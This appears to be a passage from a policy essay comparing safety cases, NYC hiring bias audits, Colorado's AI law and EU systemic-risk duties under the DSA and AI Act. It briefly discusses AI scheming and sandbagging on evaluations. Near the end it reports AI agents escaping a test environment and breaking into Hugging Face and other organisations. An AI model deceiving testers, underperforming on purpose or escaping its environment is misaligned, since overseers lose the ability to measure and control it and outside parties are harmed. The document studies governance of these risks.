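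Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, raised a different objection in a discussion among safety engineers, *NYTimes* (2014). If confirmation bias is such a big problem, he asked, why don't the people who certify civil aircraft suffer from it badly? *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message in the discussion, reports that assessors work much the same way with or without safety cases, and that some companies present identical material under both systems. This is one experienced observer's impression, but it fairly challenges the view that the bias is peculiar to safety cases.

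The Nimrod evidence supports each side on a different point. Confirmation bias explains why people accepted a fire suppression system that did not exist, but not why nobody acted on hazard H73, which BAE's engineers had recorded as unresolved. Anyone who read the entry could have asked why it was unresolved, and a different method would not have helped people who did not read the results.

The defence that Nimrod was merely bad practice also has a weakness, because if every safety case that fails counts as bad practice, no accident could count against the method. Haddon-Cave's complaints about bureaucratic safety cases, outside consultants and superficial audits were not new either. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard them. A method that organisations repeatedly misuse in the same ways may be a poor choice even if experts can use it well. Settling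 the matter would require comparing similar systems with and without safety cases. Habli and colleagues note that for most safety activities nobody has established whether they work or are worth the cost.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

An early proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), recommended using safety cases when deciding whether to release a model, but acknowledged the criticism that they can give a false sense of assurance. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published templates. Many of these rely on an "inability" argument, in which the developer uses safety evaluations to show that a model is incapable of causing a particular kind of harm.

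Feakins and colleagues warn that this work could lead to the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave described. They object that developers usually plan to build the model first and then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training and to record how it affected their choices. This would meet Leveson's objection to late assurance, but it may be harder for AI because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it, whereas an engineer can usually explain what a part of an engine does.

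Feakins and colleagues also discuss a criticism by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

Other researchers have tried to make safety cases address the reasons their arguments might fail, which safety engineers call "defeaters". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox, Krook and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a checklist of defeaters for arguments about cyberattacks. One item is whether the developer has looked for evidence against its own claim. This is the right question, though a developer could tick the box after a very brief search.

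*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models were not capable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers would oppose. The company itself listed important defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters are unresolved. They also found no analysis of how confident the company needed to be in each claim.

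This resembles the treatment of H73, where the ministry's team accepted a hazard that nobody had properly assessed. Unlike that team, these reviewers read the case and published their objections. They recommend that future reviewers judge the remaining risk and find the weakest parts of the argument before reading the developer's view. This takes very little effort and directly addresses Leveson's worry about regulators adopting the developer's mindset.

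*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on the DeepMind case and adds a "negative account", a table of reasons why the new argument might fail. Some of these defeaters remain open, including the possibility that an AI acts faster than its overseers can respond. According to the paper, open defeaters are not evidence that the case will fail. That position is reasonable for research, but before a release someone would need the authority to hold the model back until the developer had dealt with the serious ones.

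A list of defeaters can mislead if its authors choose ones that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which covers safety arguments more widely, therefore proposes recording how serious each defeater is and the reason for including or dismissing it. Under this rule, the Nimrod team would have had to write down why H73 was "Tolerable", and a reviewer could have checked the reason against the aircraft.

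## Bias audits and impact assessments in New York City and Colorado

South Wales Police lost in court because they had never tested whether their facial recognition software was biased. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission a bias audit of it every year and publish a summary. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required companies to assess AI systems used in many other important decisions, but repealed it before it took effect.

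### What the New York audit measures

An independent auditor compares how a hiring tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects applicants to move forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's selection rate to get its impact ratio.

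*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job that attracts 100 men and 100 women. If a hiring tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have long used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, though it does not prove unlawful discrimination.

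Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has confirmed in guidance that employers need not act on the audit results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, unless another law prohibited it.

Many tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants. This count can be misleading if the employer interviews only the highest scorers, as these invented figures show.

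| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scores above the median | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Scores in the top 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |

The audit would report 0.92, even though women would be less than half as likely as men to get an interview.

Employers must post the summary on their website and tell New York candidates that they use such a tool. Candidates may ask for a different kind of assessment, but employers can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires one.

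### Employers judge whether the law covers them

New York City's law applies only to software used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the city's three tests for this. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors.

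The law therefore covers an employer that gives a software score slightly more weight than an interview, but not one that weighs the two equally. Job applicants cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's judgment about whether it is covered.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined what employers did with this freedom in the first months. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search like job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

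They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These figures do not give a rate of compliance. An employer without a published audit might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software falls outside the law, might have hidden the audit deep in its website, or might never have commissioned one. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample also consisted mainly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect employers in general.

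The same uncertainty instead led at least one employer to publish an audit, along with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues cite Calfee and Craswell's work to explain why cautious firms might follow a law that does not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit result. The city can fine them between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. In a companion study, some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below it.

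The incentive to hide results may have grown since then. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to specify that an employment practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. Courts in the state had largely accepted this already. However, the amendment also gives employers a better reason to test their tools privately and fix them.

### What the published audits reveal

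Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers had not suppressed every unfavourable result. An audit usually contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%.

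Missing information made the ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose that, in the example of 100 men and 100 women, another 20 women applied but did not state their sex. The selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, if the tool rejected all 20, and 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5, if it advanced them all. Since the rate for men was 0.5, the impact ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

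Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. On the extreme assumption that all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% on the assumption that these applicants had the same make-up as the rest.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when they lack enough data on real applicants, and one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick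 and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's bias audit rules leave it largely to auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The vendor usually holds the training data and the working parts of the system, and neither the employer nor its auditor can normally inspect them. Access will also be an issue in audits of frontier developers, which Illinois will require from 2028.

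### The city's enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but applicants seldom know how a tool affected their application, or even that an employer used one. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

That December, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and that 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials did not use the official workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available to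 them.

The law's vague scope explains why nobody can count the missing audits, but not why the department overlooked so many possible faults in documents that were already public. Both problems make violations less likely to be penalized, and an employer in New York had even less reason to fear a penalty than the hypothetical firm that did the minimum when a regulator examined 15% of assessments.

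The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, and use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. Interviews could help determine whether the law covers a tool, because an official could ask recruiters how much they rely on its score.

The department has also gained a more aggressive leader and more money. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), Commissioner Sam Levine has brought over the approach he developed at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and in October the department proposed a rule to stop companies blaming their technology for violations. WilmerHale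 expects broader investigations, with a focus on large technology firms. It is still unclear how much of this effort will go into hiring audits, and an employer can still argue that it did not need an audit.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, after publicly asking legislators to revisit it. The Act would have required companies to use reasonable care, another vague standard, to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended harm to a protected group.

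According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the Act also required companies to have a risk management programme, complete a yearly impact assessment and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits.

Companies would have received some legal protection in return. Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law* (2026) describes a presumption of compliance, tied to risk management frameworks, that the attorney general could have tried to rebut. Companies that followed a recognised framework and had found and fixed violations themselves, for example through adversarial testing, would also have had a defence. The presumption could have reduced the uncertainty that leads to over-compliance, but Edelman's research suggests that it might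 also have encouraged compliance programmes that existed mainly on paper. The defence was better designed in this respect because a company had to find and correct a violation to use it.

Nobody will learn which effect would have been stronger. Legislators moved the Act's start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026). They repeatedly deadlocked over amendments, and in autumn 2025 the governor convened a working group to find a compromise. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the Act, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act while the court considered the matter.

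On 14 May 2026 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the Colorado AI Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to mounting concern about over-regulation. It cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and an EU agreement that month to delay parts of its AI Act as signs of the same concern. Industry had also heavily criticised the original Colorado law.

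### From assessments to explanations

The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A company must tell people before it uses such a tool on them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the outcome and the tool's part in it. The person can then ask the company to correct inaccurate data. They can also ask for a review by someone with authority to override the tool, where commercially reasonable.

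These duties give affected people information they can use, whereas an impact assessment might have sat unread in a company's files. But a rejected applicant who receives an explanation sees only one decision. The software might reject women twice as often as men even though every explanation looks plausible, and a company that no longer has to assess its system might not notice.

Colorado's regulators have tried to make the scope of their rules harder to evade than New York's. Under their October draft rules, a tool counts as having influenced a decision if the manager saw its score and the decision matched it, unless the employer shows otherwise (National Law Review, *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, 2026). Some speakers at a hearing that month objected that a manager might reach the same conclusion independently.

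Business groups also wanted more time. The attorney general's office had said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise does not bind future enforcement, and that the state had not published an estimate of the cost to businesses.

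Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may begin later. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the law. If xAI does so, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules.

### Do impact assessments suit general-purpose AI?

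Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, criticised Colorado's original approach in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, an essay published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, after the 2024 presidential election. He concedes that an assessment may make sense for a bank that trains a model to predict which borrowers will repay their loans. The bank's historical data may reflect past discrimination, since American lenders could refuse a woman without a male co-signer until 1974. The model has one purpose and takes a lot of time and money to introduce, so checking it first adds relatively little to the cost.

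Ball contrasts the bank with a dentist who asks a general-purpose model to help with invoices. The model fills in the forms, writes software to automate the office, and then, without being asked, builds a second model that predicts patients' future needs and proposes new prices. New prices could affect protected groups, so the dentist would probably have to write an impact assessment. The dentist has to try the AI to learn what it can do and which of its ideas are worth using, but the law requires a description of the intended uses first. Ball calls this a Catch-22.

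Ball predicts that larger companies would respond to these laws by having central committees make all AI decisions, monitoring their employees' use of AI and sticking to old plans to avoid new paperwork. As a result, he expects fewer businesses to benefit from the technology. He would exempt general-purpose models from the laws completely and limit "algorithmic discrimination" to intentional discrimination.

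Research supports part of this argument. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tester can compare a loan model's predictions with what borrowers did, on the kind of data the model will process in practice. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its benchmark results may be a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular office. However, Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should focus on how people use the models. A company that uses a chatbot to choose whom to hire raises the same concerns about discrimination as one that uses older software.

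This distinction weakens the dentist example. Automating invoices would not normally change who gets treatment or what they pay. The proposed pricing model would, but it is a statistical model with one purpose, much like the bank's. The dentist could assess it before changing any prices. The 2024 Act also had a small-business exemption that might have covered the practice. The Catch-22 is more serious for a large company whose staff keep finding new uses for the same AI, because managers cannot list those uses in advance and may forbid experiments as a precaution.

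A reader replied to Ball that American employers with more than 15 staff have documented their compliance with discrimination law for decades, so writing down how they will use AI fairly should not be a great burden. Ball asked the reader to name an earlier law that required a civil rights assessment of a particular technology before anyone could use it, and asked whether businesses in the 1990s had to document that their use of computers would not discriminate. The reader offered hiring procedures as an analogy but did not name such a law.

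The reader is correct that these are not new obligations to treat people fairly. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes that federal employment discrimination law already applies to automated decisions, and that its main statutes cover employers with at least 15 or 20 staff. But a ban on discrimination does not require a company to predict and record the effects of each new tool. Edelman's findings on symbolic compliance with the Civil Rights Act also make the precedent less reassuring than the reader suggests.

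Another reader thought it irresponsible for a dentist to reorganise a business around a system without first checking that it works. Ball sympathised but preferred independent testing organisations or insurers to a compulsory assessment. New York already has a market of independent auditors, and many of their reports are uninformative, which suggests that outside testers would need clear standards and access to good data.

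Colorado's replacement law falls between the positions of Ball and his critics. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the law excludes general-purpose language models only if nobody has configured or marketed them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. A dentist could experiment with using such a model for invoices without being subject to the law, while an employer that configures the same model to rank applicants would have to comply.

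There is very little evidence on whether assessments deter companies from adopting AI, because Colorado's assessment requirement never took effect. In New York, one of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues said it had stopped using hiring tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. Ball predicted this kind of response, but far more of the employers said that the law did not apply to them.

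## The European Union's duties to assess systemic risk

Colorado repealed its impact assessment requirement before any company had to comply, but the European Union has kept broader duties in force. Since 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services. Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed a similar duty on developers of the most capable AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces both laws, so its record with the platforms gives some indication of how it may treat AI developers.

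### Yearly assessments by the largest platforms

The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks from the design or use of their services. They must do this every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks.

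The Act lists four broad groups of systemic risk without defining the term: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and harm to health, children and people's physical or mental well-being. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform finds, so the duty is partly substantive. Each platform must also pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the assessment and the audit report, with confidential material removed.

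The first platforms carried out their assessments in 2023 and published them in late 2024. Most rated each risk before and after safeguards, as Snap did for its chatbot. In March 2025 a coalition of civil society groups complained that the reports concentrated on what users post. The groups found much less about the platforms' design choices, such as feeds that keep people scrolling, and little data on whether the safeguards worked.

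X's reports show that a risk rating can differ widely from what actually happens. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) quotes one report in which X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X's controls managed it. X treated child protection mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting access to the platform.

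Accountants can check a balance sheet against detailed accounting standards, but the platforms' auditors had no comparable standards for "diligently" or "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The Commission's audit rules require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. Some auditors therefore tested a platform against its own definitions of such terms. Auditors also gave no opinion on some obligations, particularly where the Commission was already investigating. The Act allows this if the auditor explains why.

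An audit on those terms can establish that a company did what it said it would do, but not whether it chose a sensible definition. Based on Michael Power's account of auditing, we would expect auditors to avoid that second question.

The Commission can check a company's risk assessment against evidence from the service itself. In July 2025 it reached a preliminary finding against the online shop Temu, whose assessment had relied on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. Test purchases suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys. These purchases cost little, and their results did not depend on how long or well drafted the assessment was.

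### TikTok Lite and Grok

In spring 2024 TikTok launched a lighter version of its app in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission feared that the scheme was addictive, especially for children. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to supply the assessment that the DSA requires before such a launch.

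TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. On 5 August the Commission accepted TikTok's binding promise to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to replace it with one that evaded the promise. The Commission closed the case without a fine.

The case took 105 days, which is very quick by the standards of competition or privacy law. It was also an easy case because TikTok had not produced an assessment in time, so the Commission never had to say how thorough one must be. Snap had a thin assessment and kept its product. A company that compares the two cases would learn to have a document ready before launch, but much less about how good the document needs to be.

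Later cases against TikTok have raised the question of how good a risk assessment must be. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that endless scrolling and similar features of the main app could push people into "autopilot mode". It also faulted TikTok's assessment for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a second preliminary finding from November about a "rabbit hole" effect in the recommendations. TikTok can still contest both findings before the Commission decides.

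The hardest test so far concerns the sexualised images that people made with Grok, the chatbot built into X, in late 2025 and early 2026. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026, and a separate Irish data protection inquiry followed in February.

The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reports that the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special assessment before doing so. The Commission also widened an investigation it had opened in 2023 so that it also covers X's switch to a Grok-based recommendation system. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission said in its opening statement that the risks seemed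 to have materialised.

X has published three yearly reports, and none of them assessed the chatbot Grok. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between Grok and the platform and concluded that X should have included it, because it is either part of X's own service or a "related system". If platforms could choose which products to assess, the quality of the assessments would hardly matter. New York's employers could avoid the bias audits in a similar way.

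The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other breaches: misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and restricted access for researchers. Vergnolle sees the Grok case as a test of the whole Act, because child abuse images are indisputably illegal, and a regulator that cannot act on those will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. The delay may be partly political, since the US administration is pressing the EU to enforce the DSA less. X can also argue about scope, which TikTok could not do after missing a 24-hour deadline.

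### The duty to evaluate AI models

In the AI Act, "systemic risk" covers only dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These dangers can spread widely because many other products depend on the models. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the usual American one, so the European duty covers more models.

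Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity to protect the model from theft.

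Unlike the data protection duty that Snap had neglected, this duty requires tests of the product as well as an analysis on paper. The law doesn't specify which tests, or what result would be bad enough to stop a release. Until the EU adopts technical standards, developers can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A regulator therefore needs to know a model's release date to tell whether its developer is in breach.

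### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in consultation with companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Under the safety and security chapter, a developer first writes a safety framework covering all its models, then follows the steps below for each new model.

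| Step | What the Code fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Four risks that every signatory must examine | Which other risks are systemic |
| Test the model | The kinds of test that may be suitable | Which tests are "at least state-of-the-art" |
| Judge the result | Measurable tiers, based on what a model can do | Where each tier begins, and an "appropriate" safety margin |
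| Bring in outside evaluators | The exceptions to this duty | Who is "adequately qualified" |
| Report to the regulator | Deadlines and contents | How much the public sees |
| Report serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | How hard to look for incidents |

Developers must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also search for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the model could lead to harm, so that testers have something specific to look for.

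The testing step depends most heavily on the "state of the art" standard, which the Code defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Suitable methods include question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by expert testers, and experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Developers must also try to bring out the model's full abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. They must reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly.

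A moving standard has an advantage, because a test that challenged the best models in 2025 may be useless a year later. The drawback is that the companies the Code is meant to discipline do much of the most advanced work. If every large developer ran weak tests for manipulation, a regulator would need independent research to show that better ones existed.

Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests and for improvements that users might make later. The developer makes these choices itself but must justify them.

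Two hypothetical developers could test the same model on simulated break-ins to computer networks and reach different decisions about releasing it. The first considers the risk unacceptable once a model completes 50% of the break-ins and subtracts a margin of ten percentage points, so it accepts any result below 40%. The second starts from 40% and subtracts the same margin, so it accepts any result below 30%. If the model completes 38%, the first developer may release it, but the second may not without further safeguards. Both have measurable tiers and a margin, and the Code contains no number that would show which of them is wrong.

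The duties that follow from the decision are much firmer. A signatory may develop, release or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. An American agency can approve a harmful railway after taking a hard look at its effects, but a signatory has promised to stop if it finds a risk unacceptable. That promise may tempt it to loosen its criteria for acceptable risk.

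Outside evaluators are supposed to make that harder. The developer must have independent evaluators test the model in addition to running its own tests, with two exceptions. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

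The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has begun to define "adequately qualified". The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal to score evaluators on their expertise and independence. The Office discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. New York left comparable questions largely to the auditors.

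A score does not help an evaluator who has too little access, so the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, seeks proposals for "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders would get the same kind of access as employees for an extended period. They might see unreleased models, incident records and training data. The Office has also asked when a developer could delay or redact the evaluators' findings. None of this is required yet, and the Office will hold a workshop in January 2027.

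Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it releases the model. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report. The developer must update the Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models.

The contents are better designed than those of many older assessments. The developer has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these samples to judge whether the test was any good, which nobody could do with the one-word ratings in Snap's early assessments. The public may learn much less, because a developer has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

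### What a developer gains by signing

The Code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that developers may comply by other suitable methods. But the Commission has promised signatories less paperwork and "increased legal certainty". It focuses on whether they follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A developer that doesn't sign must show that its own approach is adequate, and can expect more questions.

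Onora O'Neill wanted a statutory code for British equality assessments for much the same reason. The European Code is fairly clear on questions of form, such as when a report is due, but less clear on questions of substance. A developer that signs still has to guess whether the AI Office will consider its tests state of the art, and signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign and so gave up the easier way of proving compliance, but Article 55 still applies to any of its models that cross the threshold.

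### The AI Office's powers

Until August 2026 the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model in May 2026, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

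Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

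Unlike most of the regulators described so far, the AI Office has the power to run tests. Under a regulation that took effect on 10 August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and access to the computers that run the model, besides ordinary access to the model itself. It can require as much access as the developer's own staff have, or more. It can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the officials are testing.

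The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work, after checking whether they have had business ties with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. If the Commission proposes a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, within limits on length and format. In an emergency, the Commission can impose interim measures before opening formal proceedings.

Using these powers will take skill and equipment. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, advises the Office. The Commission has not announced any compulsory model evaluations so far.

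### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. A legal article on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

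The Commission sent questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies, and questions about safety and security to a group of developers of the most advanced models. It did not name these developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the safety and security questions covered protecting models from theft, monitoring them after release, and how much access developers give to external evaluators. The Commission also asked what the developers do with safety recommendations from outside.

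The last question is a good one because a developer has to point to a decision to show what it did with a recommendation, whereas it can answer a question about its procedures by simply sending them. If the developer has never changed anything after an outside test, the regulator has some evidence that the tests are a formality.

The requests soon became more specific. During the summer, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

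On 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She adds in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A deadline of a few days for reporting an incident is of little use if the developer has not noticed the incident.

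The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It has not yet fined any developer under these rules.

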